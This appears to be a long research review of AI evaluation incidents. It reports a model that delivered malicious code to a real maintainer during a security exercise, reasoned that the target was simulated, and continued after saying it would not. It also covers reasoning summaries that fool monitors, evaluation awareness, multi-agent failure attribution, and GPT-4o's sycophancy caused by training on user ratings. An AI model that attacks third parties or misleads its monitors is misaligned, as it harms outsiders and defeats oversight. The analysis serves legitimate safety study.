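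Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the model the question, leaving its answer in its context, and letting it resume the task. If the problem is that the model does not think about harm, its own answer should stop many of the attacks. But the answer may not stop them. In Anthropic's work on a different incident, a research model usually said it would not proceed against a real target and then continued anyway.

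In the 25 restarts with all 16 edits, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help it complete the exercise. Opus 5, which considered only the results of Mythos 5's actions, judged that they were evidence against a connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of the 25 runs, and evidence for one in only one run. As in the PyPI run, the view Mythos 5 stated moved away from what the evidence supported.

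### Arguments that all pointed one way

Mythos 5 gave reasons for saying that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds that they considered clearly invalid. The most common, in 90% of its answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent placed there for the exercise, but many human programmers use such assistants. In 34%, it argued that the exercise must have a solution and that the designers must therefore have intended this one, an argument that assumes its conclusion. In 12%, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Anthropic released the model in June 2026.

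Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model tested, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability does not explain them. All of them supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random errors would have produced some bad arguments for the other side too. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that the model was probably engaged in motivated reasoning, as Anthropic had provisionally concluded in August.

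The count has two weaknesses. The people who compiled the list knew that the maintainer was real, so they were more likely to overlook a poor argument for that conclusion than for a false one. The average also rises simply because a model answers "simulated" more often, and Mythos 5 gave that answer very often. A stricter comparison would give the arguments to judges who did not know whether the maintainer was real, and compare models only when they reached the same conclusion.

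The trend during the attack does not depend on comparing models, and is better evidence. The researchers also got better evidence by telling models to investigate whether the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 concluded every time that the maintainer was simulated, while the other models frequently said the maintainer was real. But the investigation itself took place in a simulation, so it is hard to say what the right conclusion was.

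Such arguments can also mislead a monitor, a program that checks an agent's transcript for harmful behaviour. In one of the earlier incidents, Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed the attack because the reasoning made it look permissible. A summary of the reasoning can easily make a reader who sees nothing else believe that the agent refused when it continued. In 15% to 45% of the transcripts with summarised reasoning, depending on the model, the summary contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think these refusals came from the separate model that wrote the summaries.

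### Why newer Claude models attacked less

To find out how common such attacks are, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios, several times each. Every scenario was a security exercise with a clearly stated target and began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers counted the runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons it wrote down when it did not.

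| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
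| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be difficult to carry out, so it might attack in an easier setting. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because its long reasoning filled the context before it reached the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs. The improvement is also limited to Anthropic's models, since the rate for OpenAI's models rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra.

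The stated reasons suggest that Anthropic's newer models have learned to respect limits. But these models also said much more often than Mythos 5 that someone might be testing them. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts of the restarted incident and found that a model that suspected a test generally did not attack, so they do not attribute the improvement to training.

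The two organisations' claims are compatible, although XenoSpectrum presents them as a disagreement. Better training may have contributed even if AISI cannot rule out evaluation awareness.

A rough calculation shows how much evaluation awareness would have to explain. Suppose that noticing the test always prevents an attack, and that a newer model that does not notice would attack 60% of the time, like Mythos 5. If the model notices in a share $a$ of its runs, its overall attack rate is

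$$(1 - a) \times 60\%$$

For this to equal Opus 5's 1%, $a$ must be about 98%, so evaluation awareness could be the whole explanation only if Opus 5 recognised nearly every scenario as a test.

A model can recognise a test without saying so in its output. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified a test of alignment in 45% of its answers. Some of that difference will be due to the question, which prompts the model to think about the purpose.

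In its behavioural audits, Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for links between the model's recognition of a test and its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the share of transcripts in which the tools found such a link, which was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. If the 32% applied to AISI's scenarios, the formula would give Opus 5 an attack rate of 41%, far above the 1% observed, and training or some other difference between the models would have to account for most of the improvement. But the audits covered different situations, and security exercises with an obvious temptation may be easier to recognise as tests. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognises a test but gives little or no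 estimate of how this changes its behaviour.

### An experiment that could separate the two

Sorting existing runs by whether the model mentioned a test would not show whether suspicion affected its behaviour. An unrealistic scenario may make a model both more likely to suspect a test and less likely to attempt the attack, so the two would be correlated even if suspicion had no effect.

A better experiment would keep the model the same and vary its awareness of being tested. Researchers with access to the activations could suppress the features that represent this awareness, then run Opus 5.5 through the 100 scenarios again. If its attack rate rose towards 60%, its restraint had depended on noticing the test. If the rate stayed near zero, training would be the better explanation. The experiment would need a control in which the researchers suppress unrelated features by the same amount, because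 any such change can damage a model's reasoning. The suppression would also have to leave the model's concern about harm intact, and that concern may be hard to separate from awareness of the test.

The reverse test is easier. Researchers could tell Mythos 5 that it is in an alignment test and see whether its rate falls from 60%. If the rate barely falls, noticing the test would be a poor explanation for its successors' restraint, unless they respond differently to knowing they are being tested.

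Anthropic could also vary the training directly. For its earlier investigation, it trained a version of Mythos 5 with additional tasks that reward respect for limits. Running that version and the released one through AISI's scenarios, and measuring awareness in both, would show whether the tasks lower the attack rate by themselves. The answer may still be mixed, because the tasks are themselves tests of restraint. Training on them could teach a model to respect limits, to recognise when its respect for limits is being tested, or both.

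### Why a simulated replay leaves the question open

A model in a simulated replay can correctly believe that nothing in it is real. Järviniemi and colleagues call this simulation awareness and distinguish it from recognising the purpose of the test. Simulation awareness can make the test overstate the danger, because the model may attack a target it thinks is fake when it would have spared a real one. If the model instead thinks someone is checking its behaviour, it may hold back from an attack it would otherwise have made, and the test then understates the danger.

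The first problem was serious for GPT-6 Astra, which correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but nobody can infer from them how often it would attack a real project, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the restarted incident. Most of the other models said that results were fabricated in less than 10% of runs, although GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%.

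More realistic simulations would reduce both problems, but researchers cannot prove that a simulation is realistic enough. Even if they find no sign that a model has detected a difference from reality, their methods may have missed it.

Mythos 5's behaviour in the replays can be compared with a real case. It continued its attack on the live internet until it ran out of tokens, and it also continued in the restarts, so the attack does not depend on the setting being fake. The low rates of Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 come from simulations alone and have no real case to compare with.

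Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking harmful behaviour in a simulation seriously even when the model writes that it is in one. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation when it was not. OpenAI has also found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where models were doing real work. A model that treats being in a simulation as permission to attack is therefore dangerous whenever it mistakes a real environment for a simulation.

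Letting agents work online while a monitor blocks harmful actions before they take effect could provide evidence from real settings. AISI is introducing monitoring that can do this. The monitor would record what a model tries to do to a real target, up to the first blocked action. After that, the block is part of the model's context and may reveal the monitoring.

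## Teams of agents: finding which one caused a failure

The agents in AISI's tests affected one another by accident, through notes one of them had left in public, but many developers deliberately put agents into teams. One agent plans the work, others search the web or write code, another checks the result, and each reads what the others have written. When the team gets a task wrong, the developer has to work out from a long log which agent to fix.

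Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested language models on this problem in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* Each model read the log of a failed run and had to name the agent responsible and the step where that agent made the decisive error.

### How the Who&When dataset assigns blame

The Who&When dataset contains logs of 184 failed runs by 127 teams. A program assembled 126 of the teams, each for one question, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team whose runs can take 130 steps.

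A counterfactual defines the decisive error. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a step $t$ where agent $i$ made a mistake, replace that action with a correct one, and call the resulting run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The mistake is decisive if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0$$

A mistake counts as the cause of a failed run if correcting that one step would have made the run succeed. If several mistakes meet this condition, the dataset records the earliest as the cause.

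Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. They judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without rerunning the teams to check.

GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Finding the step that caused the failure was much harder. The best method, reading the log one step at a time and stopping at the first mistake, was right in only 14.2% of cases, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

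The methods' totals were more reliable than their verdicts on individual logs. Across all the Magentic-One logs, every method correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that most often made the decisive error. That may be enough for a developer who wants to know which agent to improve.

### What raised the scores in 2026

By late 2026 the best systems found the right step in about half of the short logs and more than a third of the long ones.

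| Method | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Jin and colleagues' ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| Liao and colleagues' EMFA | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Best of five newer models, simply asked | 52.4% | 39.3% |

The last row comes from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5.6 Terra did best on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 on the long ones. The percentages correspond to 33 of 63 short logs and 11 of 28 long ones, so the 39.3% could be off by about 18 points either way by chance.

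Newer models therefore account for much of the progress, but a better procedure can achieve nearly as much with an old one. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) still used GPT-4o in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their program starts from the wrong final answer and works backwards to every step whose output contributed to it. It then moves forward through those steps, marking where an error entered, where an agent passed it on, and where an agent corrected it. Separately, it looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing. This process leaves at most four candidate steps, and GPT-4o judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. When GPT-4o had to pick the candidates without this tracing, accuracy fell to 29.4% on the short logs and 19.0% on the long ones.

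Some much simpler changes also helped. *DoVer* (2025) reports a substantial gain from numbering the steps in the log, and a further gain from giving the model the instructions the human labellers had followed.

Other researchers use a model's activations to find the step that caused a failure. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to rank the steps of a log by the activations they produce in a larger model. Zheng and colleagues found that a small Qwen model named the right step in at most 14.3% of the short logs, while a simple classifier applied to its activations found it in 47.6%. They conclude that models' activations contain more information about failures than their answers do. They may be right, but the classifier was trained on labelled examples and the model was not, so part of the difference may come from the classifier learning the labellers' habits.

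Those habits matter because they let a fixed rule pick the right step in some logs without using the logs' contents. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, point out that always naming the first step is right for 16% of the short logs, and always naming the last is right for 12% of the long ones. GPT-4o's results in the table are below both figures, while the 2026 results are well above them.

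Scores on newer datasets can be even more misleading. ReCast finds the right step in 91.4% of cases on Who&When Pro, a dataset with one error planted in each run. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of that dataset, the agent's written reasoning stops after the planted error, so picking the last step that contains reasoning gives the right answer 99.7% of the time.

### Three mistakes, each enough to explain the failure

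Suppose a user asks a team of agents how many people live in the country of Georgia. The planner tells the searcher to "find the population of Georgia". The searcher looks up the US state and reports about 11 million, but the country has fewer than 4 million. The checker compares the number with the web page, sees that they match, and approves it.

A clear instruction would have led the searcher to the right page. The searcher would also have found the page if it had reread the user's question, and the checker would have sent the answer back if it had done the same. Each of the three mistakes is decisive under the definition, because correcting any one of them would have made the run succeed.

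Who&When would blame the planner because its mistake came first. Blaming the earliest mistake is a convention, and nothing in the log supports it over the alternatives. Depending on what they think each agent ought to do, a developer might reasonably blame the searcher, because a planner cannot foresee every ambiguity, or the checker, because catching errors is its only job.

Experts disagree in the same way about real logs. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which three experts independently marked every step that contributed to a failure in 289 logs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and 56.1% had a single vote. In one example, the experts disagreed because one expected the team to search the web first and another thought it could start by writing code. The paper therefore ranks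 the steps by votes instead of choosing one. Combining verdicts from different developers' models produced a ranking closer to the experts' than combining repeated verdicts from one model.

Another approach is to divide the blame. If the run fails only when all three agents go wrong, testing one correction at a time makes each agent 100% responsible, which adds up to 300%. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, avoids this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the mistakes could be added, which here gives each agent a third. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested a program that uses this formula on an artificial run in which two steps had to go wrong together and a third did not matter. The program gave the first two steps 0.44 and 0.45, and the third about zero. The formula divides the effect fairly, but it cannot determine which agent should have avoided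 its mistake.

### When a correction only might have worked

Zhang and colleagues assume that correcting one step makes all the later steps go right. In a real team, the agents would sample their later outputs again, so a correction would only change the probability of success, as it does for a single sampled answer.

Some invented numbers for the Georgia team illustrate the effect. The searcher picks the US state 60% of the time after the ambiguous instruction and 5% of the time after a clear one. The checker misses half of the wrong answers, and the team corrects the rest. With the ambiguous instruction, the team therefore fails in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of runs. If someone had restarted the searcher in the failed run with nothing changed, the team would have had a 70% chance of success.

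To measure what a correction adds, we have to compare it with repeating the original step and letting the team continue.

| Step | Success if corrected | Success if repeated unchanged | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's instruction | 97.5% | 70% | 27.5 points |
| Searcher's lookup | 100% | 50% | 50 points |
| Checker's approval | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

The checker now has the largest effect and the planner the smallest, whereas Who&When would rank them in the opposite order. Later agents have larger effects because less is left to chance after they act, and once the checker approves the wrong number, failure is certain.

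Shah's program also has a rule for naming a single step, and it too would pick the checker. It restarts the run from each step and picks the latest one from which a new attempt still has a detectable chance of rescuing the run. Shah chose this rule because restarting from an early step also regenerates everything after it, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. The two rules therefore attribute the same failure to opposite ends of the run, and each is correct by its own definition.

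The developer probably cares more about future runs than about this one. Clear instructions would cut the failure rate from 30% to 2.5%, and a checker that never missed an error would cut it to zero. Clear instructions may be far easier to achieve than a perfect checker, which would be a good reason to improve the planner first, whichever agent caused this failure.

### Running the correction instead of imagining it

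Most systems that blame an event for a failure never correct that event and rerun the agent to see whether it succeeds. Liao and colleagues have a model judge whether the correction would have worked, and *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) lists several others that do the same. The paper argues that anyone who blames an earlier event should restore the agent's exact state, change only that event, and let the same agent continue.

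In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested diagnoses of failures by single agents in a simulated back office of an online shop. They gave 13 models the logs of 62 failures and had each model choose one step and one replacement action. They then restored the simulation to that step and let the agent finish the task five times with the replacement and five times with its original action.

The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points, but the differences between the 13 models were too small to rank them reliably. There were five failures that no model could repair. When the researchers restarted the agent from a random step with its original action, it succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without that comparison, a diagnosis could get credit for a recovery that was due to chance.

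One model, asked twice about the same 62 failures, identified the same step as the cause only 74% of the time. A developer who asks once may therefore get a confident answer that might change if they asked again.

Some failures have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif examined 596 failures by a single customer-service agent in a simulation, and in only 66 (11.1%) did they find an action that had made the goal impossible to reach. In most of the others, the agent stopped too early, for instance by handing the customer to a human while it could still have solved the problem. The share depends heavily on the agent and the task, and reached 87.4% for GPT-4.1 on telecom support. When an agent leaves something undone, it could have done it at many points, so labelling any one step as the cause is a matter of convention.

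### The common kinds of failure

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from many runs into 14 kinds, grouped in three categories, rather than looking for the one agent that caused each failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports how the failures were distributed in a version of the study that covered more than 200 runs on seven systems.

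| Category | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent disobeys the task description or repeats steps |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent ignores another's message or does not ask what it means |
| Verification | 21.3% | The team does not check its result properly |

Human labellers agreed closely on these categories, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Recognising that a team failed to check its work seems much easier than deciding which step made the run fail.

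The shares count problems that labellers found, but those problems may not have caused the failures. The Georgia run would get labels in at least two categories, because the searcher did not ask which Georgia the planner meant and the checker did not verify the answer against the question. Cemri and colleagues also found that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs", so a verification label alone cannot explain why a run failed.

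They argue that better models will not be enough, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group. Changes to a team's design brought gains of 9.4% and 15.6% in their own tests. Those teams ran on models that are now old, so the shares may have changed.

The categories also assume that the agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep a private context and adds failures missing from the earlier list, such as an agent never discovering that another one has the ability it needs.

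### Two copies of Claude left to talk

Some behaviour develops only as agents respond to each other, and no single step contains it. In May 2025, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's testing. It describes how two copies of the model, talking without a task, drifted from philosophy to consciousness, then to profuse thanks, and finally to spiritual phrases, emojis and descriptions of silence. *Claude 4*, a primer on the models, gives the frequency as 90% to 100%. Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* reports that in some conversations the copies discussed consciousness and thanked each other but stopped before the spiritual stage.

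Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. An attractor is a pattern that a system tends to settle into from many starting points. According to the card, as quoted in Stuff's *AI models might be drawn to spiritual bliss* (2025), the state emerged "without intentional training for such behaviours".

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* explains the drift as a slight bias that grows because each reply becomes the input to the next. Suppose 1% of the first message is about spiritual matters, and each reply has 1.2 times the share in the one before. After five replies the share is 2.5%, and after 20 it is 38%. Someone who tested one copy on single questions would hardly notice the bias. A human partner would probably change the subject, but a second copy has the same bias and strengthens it.

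This would explain the growth but not where the bias came from. The setting may contribute too, because two models with no task and no news have little to discuss except themselves. If the explanation is right, looking for a decisive message would be pointless. Replacing any one message would only delay the drift, since later replies would still have the same bias.

Later models settled on other subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises tests with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common main topic for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations) and Opus 4 (about 35%). For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (50%). The 35% for Opus 4 is consistent with the earlier 90% to 100%, because a conversation can reach a topic without it being the main one. The tendency to converge seems to have persisted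 while the topic changed, so one model's usual topic is a poor guide to the next model's.

### Why tests of single agents do not predict groups

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. All three require at least two agents, so testing a single agent cannot produce them.

Agents can fail to coordinate even when they are all competent and have the same goal. In one of the report's case studies, the agents are drivers that have had no practice together. If one has learned to pull over to the left for an ambulance and another to the right, they may block the road, even though each may drive perfectly among cars that share its habit.

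A test also measures how an agent responds to inputs the tester chose. In a group, most inputs come from other agents, whose messages depend on what the first agent wrote. For example, two copies of Claude talking to each other produced conversations that no tester would have thought to write.

Even when the inputs are ordinary, the agents' errors may be linked. Suppose a searcher gets 10% of its lookups wrong, and a checker, tested separately on planted errors, misses 20% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives a prediction that 2% of the team's answers will be wrong. But if both agents run on the same model, a page that misleads the searcher may well mislead the checker too. If the checker misses 80% of the searcher's actual errors, 8% of the answers will be wrong, four times the prediction, even though both separate tests were accurate. The shop agent Claudius and its chief executive,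 which also shared a model, may have had the same problem.

Testing the whole team would reveal such links, but the result would hold only for that team. A new model in the checker's role could miss different errors and send the searcher different messages. And an agent that works on the open internet will meet other agents that its developer could not test it with.

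## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users: feedback that passes through training

When two copies of Claude talk to each other, a slight bias can grow because each copy's reply becomes the other's input, but the effect ends with the conversation. Users' reactions can also feed back into training, where they change the model for everyone. OpenAI believes this contributed to the failure of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model.

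The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In its second post about the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI listed more serious effects: the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

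OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had noticed a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fault was in the model itself, unlike Anthropic's server bugs later that year, so everyone who used the new version was exposed to it.

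### Why OpenAI released it anyway

Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares their responses. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told the Times that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

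OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. According to the Times's sources, however, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that the model validated users with over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good results on its other tests against its testers' impressions. It relied on the test results, and later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025) considered the decision the biggest mistake of the episode.

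The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this problem because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the new version partly on such ratings. A model trained to get better ratings will probably get them, even if its answers are no better for users.

### The loop through training

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, which cover such things as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which creates a loop:

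1. The model answers users' questions.
2. Some users rate the answers.
3. Engineers turn the ratings into a reward signal, typically by training a second model to predict them.
4. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high predicted ratings more common.
5. The new model answers the same users, and their ratings can go into the next update.

If users rate agreeable answers a little higher, the model can become more flattering with every update. Suppose it flatters users in 10% of conversations, and each update doubles the odds. The rate rises to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. Each version seems only moderately worse than the one before, and withdrawing the latest update brings the rate back to 31%, not the original 10%.

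Something similar may have happened with GPT-4o. OpenAI restored a version from late March, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

User preferences had influenced GPT-4o even earlier. According to a Wall Street Journal report, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, OpenAI trained the model on users' choices between pairs of answers, millions of which ChatGPT collected each day. Some employees had warned that relying too much on such signals could make the model unsafe.

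The model also changes what its users want. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Fortune (2026) reported that about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o daily shortly before its planned retirement in February 2026. In December 2025 Altman asked employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep those signals from becoming too powerful.

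### How harmless changes can add up

OpenAI often tests many small changes to its training separately and then combines them in one update. The April update included changes to how feedback was used, to memory and to how recent the data was. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

Some invented scores show how this could happen. Suppose the existing reward signals score an honest answer 0.20 points above a flattering one, and each of the three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.08. The honest answer still leads by 0.12 with any one change and by 0.04 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.04, and training starts to make flattery more common. Testing the changes one at a time or in pairs would not reveal this.

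### How strong OpenAI's explanation is

OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it in what it called an "early assessment" and did not publish a test of it. The rollback is good evidence that something in the update made the flattery worse, but it removed every change at once. To find out how much the ratings contributed, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without them and compare the two models. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI examined the update's ingredients and blamed the flattery on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, but the two reporters give no measurements.

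*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of how sycophantic models mislead beginners, repeats OpenAI's explanation with less caution. It reports that OpenAI attributed the problem to the new ratings signal, but the company had blamed the combined changes. ChatGPT's memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

The two posts are also hard to reconcile. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of training its models, but in the second it presented the signal based on them as new. Willison was surprised that the company apparently had not used the ratings this way before, since it had collected them for years. Perhaps OpenAI used the same data differently when training earlier models.

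Willison had called the first post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was more critical. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, he wrote that the company had not run the right tests and questioned whether the rollback had solved the problem. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, argued that the episode was about far more than training methods. The Times investigation supports this, finding that the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success at OpenAI. Forty-two state attorneys general demanded the company's records on sycophancy in June 2026 (Tech Times, *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). Those records might contain the comparisons that the posts lack.

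### A controlled test at Meta

Researchers at Meta ran the kind of experiment that OpenAI's account lacks. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a Llama model, varying only the weight they gave to "Love" reactions, the heart emojis users can add to an answer. They then gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

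| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The goodbyes arose because users often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation. As a result, messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye at every turn, even to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions.

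The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, but once hearts had a weight of 0.3, the other two made up only 77% of the total. A new signal can therefore weaken the old ones even if their weights stay the same, much as OpenAI suspected.

Because only the weight on hearts differed, this is strong evidence that training on users' reactions changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. It doesn't show that the same thing happened to GPT-4o, because Han and colleagues measured tone and goodbyes, not whether the model agreed with false or dangerous ideas, and people may use a heart differently from a thumbs-up.

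### Too small to see in one conversation

The Meta experiment needed so many prompts because users give hearts to only about 0.1% of answers. An increase of 9.7% means 1,097 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. Chance typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 46, so an increase of 97 is just large enough to detect. With 10,000 answers per version, the researchers would have had to distinguish 11 hearts from 10.

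Flattery is more common than hearts, but a single example is still weak evidence. Suppose an old version flatters users in 10% of conversations and a new one in 20%. If a conversation is equally likely to have come from either version, finding flattery in it raises the probability that it came from the new one only from 50% to 67%. In 200 conversations from each version, there would be about 20 flattering ones from the old and 40 from the new, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce.

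However, somebody first has to define flattery and count it. OpenAI had more than enough conversations to do this in April 2025, but its release tests did not include such a count. Users still noticed the change within days, probably because it was large and they could compare examples online. Anthropic has since reported sycophantic behaviour by Claude in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, in a passage that Willison quoted in 2026.

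OpenAI now has a way to make such counts before a release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method that takes real conversations with an older model, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. Other models then grade the new answers to estimate how often each kind of misbehaviour will occur. In the 13 comparisons where the rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

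The estimates can still be far off. GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but it did so 35.2 times. The method also regenerates only one answer per conversation, so it can't show how a model and its users influence each other over several weeks.

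### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI had more success explaining another odd habit. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was even more noticeable with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

The first clue was that most mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT let users choose. This personality, "Nerdy", had instructions to use language playfully. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of those mentions, which is about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

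The instructions explained part of this. To find out whether training had contributed, the researchers compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. One reward signal, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

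OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without those instructions. OpenAI also reuses some of its models' answers as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. The habit could therefore grow through a loop that did not need users' ratings.

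This cause was easier to find than the cause of the flattery. A program can count the word "goblin", the Nerdy personality narrowed the search to a small group of responses, and OpenAI could examine each reward signal's scores separately. Flattery has no telltale word, so people or another model would have to judge every answer. Anthropic had a similar difficulty when it searched the training of Mythos 5 for the origin of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. OpenAI could still have audited GPT-4o in the same way, by labelling the flattering answers from its training and checking which signals scored them higher, but it has published no such audit.

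The goblin explanation is the stronger of the two because OpenAI measured what the suspected reward favoured. But the reward may have favoured playfulness in general, with goblins being common in playful answers. Scoring the same answers again with "goblin" replaced by an ordinary noun would help to settle this. The habit could spread either way, because training reinforces the whole answer, including any mention of goblins.

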